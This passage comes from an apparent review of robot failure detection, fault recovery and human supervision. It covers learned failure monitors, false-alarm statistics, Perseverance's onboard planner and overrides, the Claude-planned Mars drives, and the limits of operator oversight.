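The predictor seems to use the actions, since its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the researchers gave it actions from a different run of the same task. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5.) ReAP is also fast. The image detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the policy's computing time.

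Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other detectors on simulated tabletop tasks, using two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0. The table gives averages over five threshold settings, set for nominal false-alarm rates of 5 to 25%. "Timing" is the average gap between the alarm and the start of the failure, as a percentage of the length of the run. A plus sign means the alarm came before the failure. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the detection counts and balanced accuracies in the paper.

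| Detector | OpenVLA: failures detected | OpenVLA: false alarms | OpenVLA: timing | π0: failures detected | π0: false alarms | π0: timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8.1 | 78% | 5% | +4.5 |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | −48.7 | 85% | 12% | −17.7 |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 24% | −13.8 | 84% | 9% | −4.4 |
| SAFE-MLP (classifier on the policy's internal activity) | 49% | 12% | −5.0 | 84% | 11% | −1.9 |
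| STAC | – | – | – | 94% | 78% | +7.6 |

ReAP was the only detector in the table that, on average, warned before the failure without flagging most of the successful runs. The tradeoff was more false alarms on OpenVLA and fewer detected failures on π0. FIPER raised few false alarms on OpenVLA, but its alarms came almost half a run too late. The timings are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began, and they exclude failures that a detector missed.

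STAC's 78% false-alarm rate is far above the 6% that Agia found in the box-closing task. The policies and tasks were different, and Liu and colleagues also used another kind of threshold, so a detector's false-alarm rate on one robot is a poor guide to its rate on another.

Using two alarms, either of which can signal a failure, increases the number of false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate can reach 2α. At one threshold setting on OpenVLA, ReAP detected 62 of 75 failures and raised 21 false alarms in 75 successful runs. Requiring both of its alarms to go off would have detected 41 failures with 6 false alarms.

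In a smaller test, the most relevant one for unfamiliar environments, the researchers trained the detectors on seven of the ten tasks and tested them on the other three. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 on familiar tasks, even though its thresholds were set using runs of the new tasks. The other detectors scored between 0.59 and 0.66. A detector that learns from failures therefore has much the same weakness as the policy it monitors, and works best on the kinds of failure in its training data.

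### How well a clock does

Many published results may also overstate how well detectors work. In most tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. Failed runs therefore last longer, and a detector can score well by raising an alarm late in any run still going. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing detectors with a clock that uses no sensor data. The clock raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than nearly all the successful calibration runs.

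The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks in FIPER's own test data. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER scored 0.71. Both caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER raised false alarms on 56% of the successful runs and the clock on 6%. On Sentinel's chair-pushing runs, the clock scored 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for versions of STAC and 0.95 for GPT-4o. With only 20 runs, GPT-4o's lead over the clock could easily be due to chance.

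To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes with one policy and changed only the rule for ending an episode. The clock scored 0.97 when episodes ended at success, but 0.50, the same as guessing, when all episodes had the same length.

The detectors may still be useful despite this result, since the clock was never significantly better than FIPER on a measure that also rewards early alarms. But the result weakens the evidence that they recognise trouble from what the robot's cameras show. In a further test with 1,248 episodes, Li and colleagues measured how often a monitor ranked a failing run above a successful one. Adding camera images to data on the robot's state and actions raised this rate by only 0.35 percentage points, short of the 2 points they had set in advance as a useful gain.

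Li and colleagues did not test ReAP, whose training labels also rise with time in failed runs. Its early warnings are some evidence that it does more than track elapsed time, because a detector that uses only elapsed time can't raise an alarm until most successful runs would have ended. Comparing ReAP with such a detector would still be a sensible next test.

Clocks are useful for monitoring field robots because they cost almost nothing and unfamiliar surroundings don't affect them. AUV teams already use them, as with nupiri muka's time limits and ABE's weight-release timer. A clock can show that a robot is late, but it can't warn of an imminent collision.

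### What false alarms cost on a long mission

The simulated runs above were a few hundred steps long at most, while an AUV may work for a day and a rover for years. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a short test can be far too high for a mission of that length. If a detector has a probability p of raising a false alarm in any minute, and the minutes are independent, then over T minutes

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

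Suppose that p is 0.001, or one false alarm every 1,000 minutes on average:

| Mission | Minutes | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 11 hours, like Autosub2's first run under the Fimbul Ice Shelf | 660 | 48% | 0.66 |
| One day | 1,440 | 76% | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 43,200 | almost 100% | 43 |

An AUV that turns back at every alarm would abandon almost half of its 11-hour missions because of false alarms. To cut the chance of a needless return to 1% per mission, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 1,100 hours. Guaranteeing that 1% limit with the conformal rule would take at least 99 successful missions of the same kind, but Autosub3's 2009 campaign under the Pine Island ice shelf had six.

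When real problems are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Suppose real problems occur once every 100 hours on average and the detector catches 90% of them. At p = 0.001, it raises an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 6 false ones every 100 hours. Only 13% of its alarms are therefore real.

Whether the robot should respond anyway depends on what is at stake. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a response would prevent, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average if

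qL > (1 − q)C

If only 13% of alarms are real (q), stopping is worthwhile only when the loss from ignoring a real failure (L) is at least 6.7 times the loss from a false alarm (C). A rover that stops may lose a day of driving, which is minor compared with getting stuck for good. Ingenuity had no safe way to stop and wait, so a false alarm could itself be dangerous. C can be as large as the loss of the whole vehicle, as when ispace lost its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander because of a false alarm about a working altimeter.

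A robot can reduce false alarms by waiting until the score has been above the threshold for several frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would have a chance of one in a million. The real improvement is much smaller because successive frames usually show the same ground in the same light, so if one is misleading, the next probably is too. Waiting also delays the response to a genuine failure.

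Another way is to make alarms easier for people to check. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a monitor that breaks down a policy's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable fact such as "gripper near bowl". MIND's score is a weighted sum of measurements of these features, so it can report which of them contributed most to an alarm. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, for example, people can tell from the report whether the policy decided to close too early or misjudged the bowl's position. In simulation with the policy π0.5, MIND ranked failing behaviour above successful behaviour 99% of the time. Using the policy's full internal activity instead gave almost the same ranking but twice as many false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND only on manipulation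 tasks, where the list of useful facts is fairly short. For a rover on unknown ground, engineers would have to decide in advance which facts to look for.

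## How robots respond to faults and recover

A fault response is the action a robot takes by itself once its software declares a fault. Declaring a fault helps only if the robot has a safe response. Stopping is the simplest response and requires almost no knowledge of what went wrong. Other responses rely on knowing where the robot has been, what it still has to do, or what effect its actions have after the fault. They can achieve more, but they can do harm if that knowledge is wrong.

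### Stopping and waiting

A spacecraft can respond to a fault by entering safe mode. The software interrupts planned activities, switches off instruments it doesn't need, points the solar panels at the Sun, keeps the electronics warm and listens for commands from Earth. The spacecraft does not have to identify the fault, but it must be able to stay in this state for days. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto, when two demanding tasks overloaded its main computer. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the team had the spacecraft working normally again within days. Waiting for help during the flyby would have meant missing Pluto, so for those days engineers had programmed the spacecraft to restart and continue its observations.

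A robot that needs constant control, such as Ingenuity in flight or Schiaparelli during its descent, cannot respond to a fault by waiting. Waiting can also fail if the fault keeps the robot from resting. In January 2004, the Mars rover Spirit began restarting its computer repeatedly because the software ran out of working memory while loading the file list from flash memory. Restarting clears a temporary error, but this one came back every time, and the restarts kept Spirit awake at night and drained its batteries. Engineers on Earth eventually got it to start without using the flash memory.

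### Switching to a simpler controller

If a robot can't just stop, a simpler controller may be able to keep it safe. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the robot. A monitoring system can switch control to a backup that is simple enough for engineers to verify by analysis and testing. This design suits learned controllers, which are usually too complex to verify.

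The monitor can't wait until the robot is in danger. Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the robot safe from then on. The main controller may stay in charge only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

where x is the present state and Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the robot could get into before the backup can next take over, a time Δ later. A robot that is still on solid ground but moving too fast to stop before a ledge is outside R.

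For a robot driving towards a ledge at speed v, with a backup that brakes at a deceleration a, the condition becomes

distance to the ledge > vΔ + v² / (2a)

If a robot approaches a ledge at 2 metres per second, with half a second between checks and a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs 1 metre for the delay and 2 metres for braking, so the backup has to take over at least 3 metres from the ledge. On icy ground, where the robot can brake at only 0.25 m/s², it needs 9 metres. A monitor that switches at 3 metres would then let the robot go over the ledge at about 1.7 metres per second, even though the switch and the backup both worked as designed.

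The guarantee therefore depends on the model used to calculate R and on the state estimate, but not on how good the learned controller is. On the space station, NASA's standard controller took over from the learned one and held Astrobee still, which worked well for a slow robot in free fall. But if Astrobee's position estimate was wrong, as its team suspects, a backup using the same estimate could have held it in the wrong place.

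### Retracing steps and trying again

A robot that has just come from a safe place can often return there if it has a record of its route and the route is still open. Drifting sea ice, for example, can close it. *Fare* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds this kind of recovery to learned controllers that steer a robot by camera. It trains the controller to compress familiar images into numbers that stay close to a standard bell curve, so an image whose numbers lie far from that curve is probably unfamiliar. It also produces a heat map showing which parts of the image contributed most to its being flagged as unfamiliar.

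Fare chooses the robot's response by dividing the heat map into left, middle and right. If the unfamiliar part is on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its recent commands in reverse order. If the alarm continues after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and requests help.

The researchers tested Fare on a four-legged Spot robot, running ten trials of each situation. The table shows the results for one of their two controllers and for a version that did not use the heat map and chose its moves at random.

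| Situation | Correct response | Detected | Handled | Handled with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Ask for help | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Obstruction with a way out nearby | Find the way out | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Person or object suddenly close by | Back off, then continue | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Fare did best in dead ends, where the correct response was to give up. With the heat map, the robot took 8.5 seconds to respond correctly in dead ends, compared with 17.4 seconds for the random version. In some of the trials with a way out, however, false patches on the heat map steered the robot back into the obstruction. Fare completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park without an intervention, recovering from clutter, a corner and a type of railing that was not in its training data. This test covered only one route, on ground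 that gave the robot good footing.

Replaying commands in reverse returns a robot to its starting point only if each reversed command undoes the original, which is often not the case on loose ground. If a rover slips 50% on the way up a slope and not at all on the way down, 10 metres of wheel travel each way take it 5 metres up and then 10 metres down, leaving it 5 metres below its starting point on ground it may never have seen. Following the recorded path by visual odometry would avoid this, as long as the cameras have visible features to track.

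After a fault, a robot arm usually needs to repeat the step that failed, so its software has to identify that step. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to identify from camera images the current phase of a task, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is complete. A separate program uses this output to start one of several recovery routines that engineers wrote beforehand.

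RoboMonitor was tested on a pair of real robot arms, one of which picks up a reel and hands it to the other to place in a box. Over 40 trials there were 18 failures. RoboMonitor caught 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13, or 72% of all failures. It completed 35 trials. RoboMonitor never triggered a recovery by mistake, but with only 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7% per trial. The arms worked in a prepared industrial cell, on a task that was in the monitor's training data. The result is good evidence that scripted recovery works on familiar failures, but it provides little evidence about how well it would work in unfamiliar places.

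### Missed triggers and late recoveries

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery method that doesn't need a script for each kind of failure. Each time the policy chooses its next actions, the method samples two proposals from the same camera images. If they differ by more than a threshold twice in a row, it searches successful demonstrations of the same task for the moment that looks most like the present one. It then moves the arm one step towards the pose recorded at that moment, adjusting the movement to the scene, and returns control to the policy. Calculating the correction takes about 84 milliseconds.

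On LIBERO-Plus, the simulated tabletop tasks with changed conditions, RESETTLE raised the success rate of the QwenPI policy from 80.2% to 84.6%. It helped most when the arm started in an unusual pose, where success rose from 61.0% to 82.4%, compared with a rise from 55.7% to 59.9% when the camera view changed. RESETTLE moves the arm towards a known good pose, which remedies a bad pose but doesn't correct errors in how a policy interprets the camera view.

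The paper also shows 14 simulated failures in detail. In seven of them, recovery never started. In one of these, the robot put cream into a bowl and knocked the bowl out of position. In another it placed butter outside the basket, and in a third it picked up the wrong object. The two proposals agreed each time because the policy was consistently wrong. STAC, the detector that compares successive plans, also misses consistent errors.

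In the other seven runs, recovery started but the task still failed. In one, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, and recovery started only after the arm had moved on without it. Twice the robot was still trying to grasp an object when it reached the maximum number of actions. In other runs, the robot had picked up two objects at once or the bowl was stuck against the drawer, and small corrections to the arm's pose were not enough. One robot that was supposed to open a drawer moved toward a wine bottle instead, and recovery did not change its goal.

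Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind is. The trigger rates better indicate how often the method misses a failure, and they vary widely between policies. With QwenPI, the trigger condition was met in 78 to 100% of failed runs, depending on what had changed, but also in 9 to 43% of successful ones. With SmolVLA, a policy tested on a different set of tasks, it was met in only 24% of failed runs. RESETTLE also needs successful demonstrations of the same task, which a robot in a new kind of place may not have.

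### Replanning with the On Board Planner

To replan, a robot must know which tasks remain and what each one needs. Perseverance has replanned its activities on Mars since 5 October 2023, using software called the On Board Planner. Earlier Mars rovers followed a list of activities with fixed start times. Operators had to allow for the longest likely duration of each activity and the coldest likely motors, so the rovers often sat idle. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites an analysis of Perseverance's predecessor Curiosity in which activities used 28% less than planned on average.

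The planner instead receives a list of activities with priorities, permitted time windows, and conditions such as a minimum battery charge. For example, operators can require the rover to finish a drive before it photographs its new surroundings. The planner then works as follows:

1. It takes the activities in order of priority and puts each one in a slot that meets all its conditions, adding time to heat the motors and to sleep.
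2. During the day, a second program starts an activity early if the previous one has finished and there is enough energy, or delays it if the previous one is still running or the motors are still cold.
3. If the delay becomes too long, that program cancels the activity's slot, and the planner looks for another.
4. The planner also makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals.

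The Mars rover's scheduling software never moves an activity already placed in the current schedule. It can therefore miss a better arrangement, but the calculation is short enough for the rover's 133-megahertz processor, which also runs other tasks. Before the first release, engineers checked 154 requirements in simulations and on test computers, partly by converting plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars.

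*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols and made 10,688 schedules, about 16 per sol. There were few anomalies, and none forced the team to return to fixed start times. This is some of the best evidence that a deployed robot can safely change its own plans, because it covers nearly two years of real operations. However, the evidence comes from the planner's developers, and the people who wrote the plans knew what the planner could handle.

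Perseverance's operators can mark activities as optional, to run only if time and energy are left over. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully and added about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover also spends fewer sols just recharging, which that figure leaves out. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reports an increase of more than 10% in science productivity. Both figures measure how much work the rover gets done, so they don't show whether it fails less often.

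Perseverance's planner can reschedule the rest of the day after a drive stops early, but it does not work out why an activity failed. It also does not choose what to study, which activities matter most or where to drive. The planner was already in use when the rover struggled on the Summerland Trail in October 2024, but people on Earth had to find a way up the slope.

When start times are flexible, several activities that run long can push a drive past its latest permitted start, so that the rover misses the drive. Chien recommends that operators set cut-off times for the activities before the drive.

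### Relearning what actions do

Replanning fails if the robot's actions no longer have the effects that the plan assumes. The robot then has to learn their new effects by trying them. Antoine Cully, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and colleagues showed in 2015 how a six-legged robot could do this after losing the use of a leg. Before the damage, a simulation had produced a catalogue of thousands of gaits, each with an expected speed. The damaged robot tried a promising one, measured its actual speed, updated the expected speeds of similar gaits and tried the next. In less than two minutes, it found one that worked. But the robot was on a laboratory floor, where a bad attempt wasted only a few seconds. On a steep slope or in the air, a single bad attempt could destroy the robot.

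A robot can also learn what in its surroundings disturbs it. The software in *Don't Fool Me Twice* (Ravie, Jong and colleagues, 2026) waits until the robot strays too far from its path or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. It then sends a vision-language model an image and a description of what happened, and asks for the likely cause, such as a fan. The next step is to estimate how far the effect reaches:

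f(x) = A Σ exp(−½ Q(x − cⱼ)) + b, summed over all j

Here f(x) is the disturbance expected at position x, and the cⱼ are the centres of the small cubes that make up the object in the robot's map. Q is the squared distance, scaled by how far the effect spreads horizontally and vertically. A is the strength of the effect, and b is the background level. The software fits the strength, spread and background to the errors it has just measured. When the robot later sees another fan, it can predict the disturbance and plan a path around it.

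In a simulated warehouse with fans, vents and open windows, a drone that learned from experience how far each hazard reached survived 81.8% of its flights. A version that learned from experience but kept a fixed 2.5 metres from every hazard survived 72.7%. A planner that asked a vision-language model for possible dangers in advance survived 59.1%, and one that only avoided solid obstacles survived 40.9%. The paper describes 25 trials, but these percentages match whole numbers of flights only if there were 22, so the top two results were probably 18 and 16 survivals. The extra benefit of learning each hazard's reach was therefore about two flights, which could easily be due to chance.

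Ravie and colleagues hung plain bedsheets in a corridor to leave a wheeled robot's visual odometry without features to track. The method they tested cut the average time the robot spent with a poor position estimate from 8.3 to 3.7 seconds. These averages cover only successful runs, so they don't show how many failures the method prevented.

A robot can learn from a hazard only if it survives the first encounter and the cause of the trouble is visible. Ingenuity had trouble over featureless sand on two flights before its last, but the second ended with it on the sand. A rover that attributed its trouble at Summerland Trail to the slope's appearance might later have avoided good routes that looked the same.

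### Recovering from faults that nobody imagined

Most of these responses depend on engineers having anticipated what might go wrong, including RoboMonitor's recoveries, Fare's moves and the On Board Planner's rules for failed activities. A script for a blocked wheel doesn't help if the fault is something else, and the qualification problem implies that no list of scripts can be complete.

One reply is that a robot doesn't need a script for every fault if it can diagnose the fault and plan its own way out. Engineers describe each component, the ways in which it can fail and the readings that each failure would produce. The software then looks for the most probable combination of component states, m, that fits the readings:

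m* = arg max P(m), over every m whose predicted readings match the actual ones

Suppose a rover's wheel counter shows no rotation, but the motor is drawing its normal current. A blocked wheel would make the current rise and a broken gear would make it fall, so the software rejects both explanations. A failed counter would explain both readings. A planner then searches the rover's available actions for a sequence that still reaches the goal, such as driving on with the other five counters. Engineers don't have to write that sequence beforehand, and the same method can handle two simultaneous faults that no engineer considered together.

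NASA tested autonomous fault recovery in space in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of a week. In response to simulated faults, Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that had apparently failed, ignored a sensor that gave false readings and, when a thruster stuck, switched to a way of steering that did not need it. A real fault also occurred in Remote Agent itself when two parts of the program ended up waiting for each other, and people on the ground had to work out what had happened.

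With diagnosis, engineers no longer have to foresee each combination of faults, but they still have to describe the components, their possible failures and the effects of each action. Schiaparelli had no second way to land, and a plan assembled during its six-minute descent would have been untested.

General-purpose AI models might fill some gaps in hand-written recovery rules, because they contain information about far more kinds of trouble than engineers would write down. In a simulated test by Chen and colleagues, a robot policy completed 15% of 100 trials by itself and 42% when GPT-5.5 planned the task and responded to feedback. Adding RESETTLE raised this to 50%. These results give the idea some support, although part of the gain may come from better initial planning rather than recovery.

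There is much less evidence from deployed robots. The AUV Autosub2 found its way around a ridge of drifting ice, and ABE backed out several times after getting stuck, but both followed rules that engineers had written for such cases. Remote Agent ran for only a few days, and the faults it overcame were simulated. When Spirit kept restarting and when Perseverance couldn't climb, people worked out a new way to recover. They had time because both rovers could survive for days without a solution.

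## Human supervision and intervention

How much people can help a field robot depends on whether it can wait for instructions, how long a signal takes to reach it, and how much data the communication link can carry. Perseverance's team could spend three weeks finding a way up Summerland Trail because the rover could wait.

### What people do before, during and after a mission

A Mars rover's supervisors do most of their work before it moves. They choose the route, mark keep-out zones, set limits on slip and tilt, and test the commands in simulation. They can't help during the drive. According to NASA, a reply to a message from the rover would take between 6 and 45 minutes. In practice it often takes until the next day, because the rover sends most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead only at certain times.

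Afterwards, the team studies what happened. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that shows planners why the rover chose one path over the others. The team can then change the limits that earlier engineers set. When Perseverance landed, its navigation software limited it to slopes of no more than 16 degrees. Maimone and colleagues trace this limit to the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand. The limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor for three years, but in spring 2024 it helped cause the two months in which people had to guide the rover by hand. Engineers then used Monte Carlo simulations to justify a higher limit.

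This kind of help can take more than a year. The related changes to the flight software went into use only in August 2025. Some stayed switched off because engineers had removed motors from the full-size test rover on Earth for another experiment and could not finish the driving tests.

Bandwidth limits supervisors as much as delay does, as Perseverance's team found in autumn 2026. On 30 October the rover's main relay radio stopped sending its regular signal to the computer, and the backup radio was found to transmit at half power (Posch 2026, *NASA’s Perseverance And Odyssey Teams Investigate Technical Issues*). The rover entered safe mode, and engineers shut down both radios (David 2026, *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity’s Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*). That left a direct link to Earth at 800 bits per second, compared with up to 2 million through an orbiter. A one-megabyte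 image would have taken almost three hours to send instead of 4 seconds, and planning a drive requires many images. By 9 December the rover had resumed its science, though the relay radios were still not working normally (Wicho 2026, *El rover Perseverance retoma su actividad científica*).

The relay orbiters are ageing too. NASA had four in late 2025, when it lost contact with one of them, MAVEN, and both rover teams had to adjust their daily plans. It has since ended the mission of another, Mars Odyssey.

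The supervisors of an AUV under an ice shelf have to make all their decisions in advance, including what the vehicle should do if something goes wrong. By contrast, an operator with a live link can take over within a second or two, as one did when Miki and colleagues' walking robot headed for a cliff near Zermatt.

| | Mars rover | AUV under an ice shelf | Robot with a live link |
|---|---|---|---|
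| Time to get an answer | 6 to 45 minutes, often a day in practice | No answer until it returns | Usually under a second, plus the operator's thinking time |
| Data rate | Up to 2 million bits per second through an orbiter | None, or a slow acoustic link near the ship | Usually enough for video |
| Before | Choose the route, set limits, simulate the commands | Write the whole mission and every fault response | Set the goal and the limits |
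| During | Nothing while it drives | Nothing once it is out of range | Watch, steer or stop the robot |
| After | Diagnose faults, change limits, plan the next day | Recover the vehicle and its data, or search for it | Repair, retrain, repeat |

A rover can also survive for a while without its supervisors. Wildfires near JPL closed the laboratory on 8 January 2025 and suspended Perseverance's operations for twelve days, which is longer than an AUV's battery would have lasted.

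### The override on sol 1347

People sometimes have good reason to switch off a robot's protection. On sol 1347 (3 December 2024), planners replaced the standard protection against visual odometry failures for Perseverance's third drive across the bland ground near Lookout Hill. Their own check required visual odometry to succeed once every 20 metres.

The standard protection exists because a rover that can't measure its motion can't measure its slip either. Its wheels may be gripping well or spinning in place, so the safe assumption is that they are spinning. The planners kept that assumption and used the rover's design specifications to work out how long it could keep driving if it were true. The limit was 20 metres of wheel travel, or about eight minutes at top speed. Even if the wheels had started spinning immediately after a successful measurement, the new check would have stopped the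 rover at about the limit from which it could still escape.

The planners also had evidence that the wheels would not spin. The ground had been firm during the previous two drives, and slip had returned to manageable levels after the climb up Summerland Trail. They could see in the images that the surface was too smooth for the software to track, which explained the failures without any loss of grip. Perseverance's software could use none of this information. Its terrain map contains the shape of the ground but not its firmness, and the software cannot determine why a match between two images failed. It also had no rule relating the design specification to the number of failures it should tolerate.

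The failures continued for the first 26 metres of the drive. At least one measurement must have succeeded in that distance, or the 20-metre check would have stopped the rover.

The override was well justified, but only for that hill. On soil like Summerland Trail's, 20 metres of unmeasured wheel travel would have been much riskier. The rover's position estimate also becomes less accurate while visual odometry is failing. If the wheels slip an unmeasured 10% over 20 metres, the rover ends up 2 metres behind its estimated position, which matters near a keep-out zone.

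Other overrides on Perseverance worked less well. On sol 1456 the team tried to grind a patch on a rock called Great Mountain, even though they had noted that its surface was more uneven than their guidelines allowed. They accepted the risk because the scientists were very interested in the rock. The drill's stabilisers slipped early, the drill stopped, and the rover got no usable patch. On sol 1565 the team tried a rock so small that it was likely to turn under the drill, after deciding that this could stop the operation but not damage the rover. The rock did move and caused a fault, but by then the drill had gone deep enough for the instruments to study the patch. In both cases the team knew the rule and why it existed, and based the decision on how bad a failure would be.

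### The drives that Claude planned

Planning a drive takes skilled people a lot of time, so JPL has tried giving part of the work to an AI model on Earth. On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints written by Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic. Waypoints are points on the route where the rover takes up new instructions, and human planners usually place them no more than 100 metres apart.

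According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude planned the route from high-resolution orbital images and slope data from elevation models. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and drew a continuous path past them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its draft, then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format planners use.

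The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions along the route. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly than orbital images did, and the planners divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

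JPL says Claude had the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images. Anthropic's account fits better with JPL's own list of inputs, all of which came from orbit. The difference matters because the only correction either source describes depended on the ground-level images.

Perseverance still chose its own path between the waypoints. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows the second drive from above, with the planned and actual routes side by side. Human drivers set the first short stretch using images of the ground ahead. After that, the self-driving software could pick any path within "keep-in zones", areas drawn around the route. Claude therefore had no control over the rover while it was moving and could not react to rocks.

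Two successful drives show that the method can work from start to finish, with commands that the rover accepts and a route it can follow, but they provide very little evidence of how reliable it is. If one AI-planned drive in three failed, two in a row would still succeed 44% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty fail would take 59 drives without a failure. Even a long series would mostly measure the reliability of the whole system, because the simulation, the planners and the rover's own hazard avoidance could each have stopped a bad waypoint from doing harm. A better test would compare how often reviewers had to correct Claude's plans with how often they had to correct plans made by people. According to Anthropic, the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but they had used it for only two drives when they made that estimate.

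There is no sign yet that AI route planning has become routine. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) still described it as a tool that NASA was testing. According to *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (JPL, October 2026), rover planners on Earth set the waypoints and the rover chooses the path between them.

### When supervision causes the failure

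People can also break a working robot. In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had operated on Mars for more than six years, controllers sent it new software to improve battery charging. The commands overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna, and nobody heard from it again. In a much milder case, Verma and colleagues changed nine of Perseverance's motor settings to protect the brakes, and those changes later caused the steering faults on easy ground that followed the climb.

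Mistakes are more likely when operators have to act quickly over a poor link. The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US military's research agency held in June 2015, tested operators under these conditions. Twenty-three teams sent robots, most of them humanoid, through a mock disaster site with eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door and climbing stairs. Each run lasted up to an hour. The operators were out of sight of the robots, and once a robot was indoors, they had a constant link of only 9,600 bits per second. Faster data arrived in one-second bursts with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

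Christopher Atkeson and colleagues from the team WPI-CMU compared the teams' accounts afterwards and concluded that operator errors were the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance. People made mistakes under pressure even after long practice in realistic conditions. WPI-CMU's own robot scored 14 of 16 possible points over two runs without falling or needing anyone to touch it, and the team argued that detecting errors early, whether the robot's or the operator's, can prevent falls. The conclusion about operator errors is an informed judgement based on the teams' descriptions of their own runs, and it doesn't establish what share of the falls operators caused.

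An operator's mistake is also hard for a robot to catch. Software can refuse a command that would obviously make the robot fall, but a command that looks odd may be the operator's response to something the robot's sensors missed. A check strict enough to stop every bad command would probably have stopped the drive on sol 1347 too.

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and a mock underground station for objects such as backpacks and phones. Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots or see their data during a run. In the September 2021 final, teams had an hour to find 40 objects. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each scored 23, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break.

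The supervisor had to launch robots, redirect those that were stuck or searching the same place, and check the possible objects they had detected. A report scored only if it named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Each team had a limited number of reports, so someone had to weed out false detections, which left less time for managing the robots.

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich had proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. If a robot can work alone for a time NT before its performance drops too far, and then needs a person's attention for a time IT, the number is about

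N = NT / IT + 1

If each robot can work alone for 5 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can run six. If unfamiliar ground cuts the 5 minutes to 1, the same person can run only two, and the other four wait. This calculation assumes that the robots need help at different times. In a new environment, several may well get stuck on the same kind of obstacle at once, so the real number is likely to be lower.

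### Bainbridge's argument

More autonomy should reduce the number of operator errors, since people would have less to do, but it may also make the remaining errors worse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which is mostly the easy and regular part of a job. Operators are left with the hardest cases and get less practice than before, so their skills fade. Someone who steps in only occasionally also has to work out what the system has been doing before they can help.

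People are not well suited to watching for trouble. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which need human help least often, may need the most investment in operator training.

Perseverance's driving closely fits the first half of Bainbridge's argument. The software drives on ordinary ground, and people take over where it finds no path or the wheels slip too much. The second half fits less well so far, because planners still prepare nearly every drive and so get regular practice. They also have hours to think, a simulator, and colleagues to check their work, whereas the operators she had in mind might have only minutes.

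AI route planning could weaken that practice. Anthropic lists less time spent on training as an advantage, but planners who only review routes may gradually get worse at finding them on hard slopes. Planners could draw some routes themselves and compare them with the model's, but that would take up some of the time saved.

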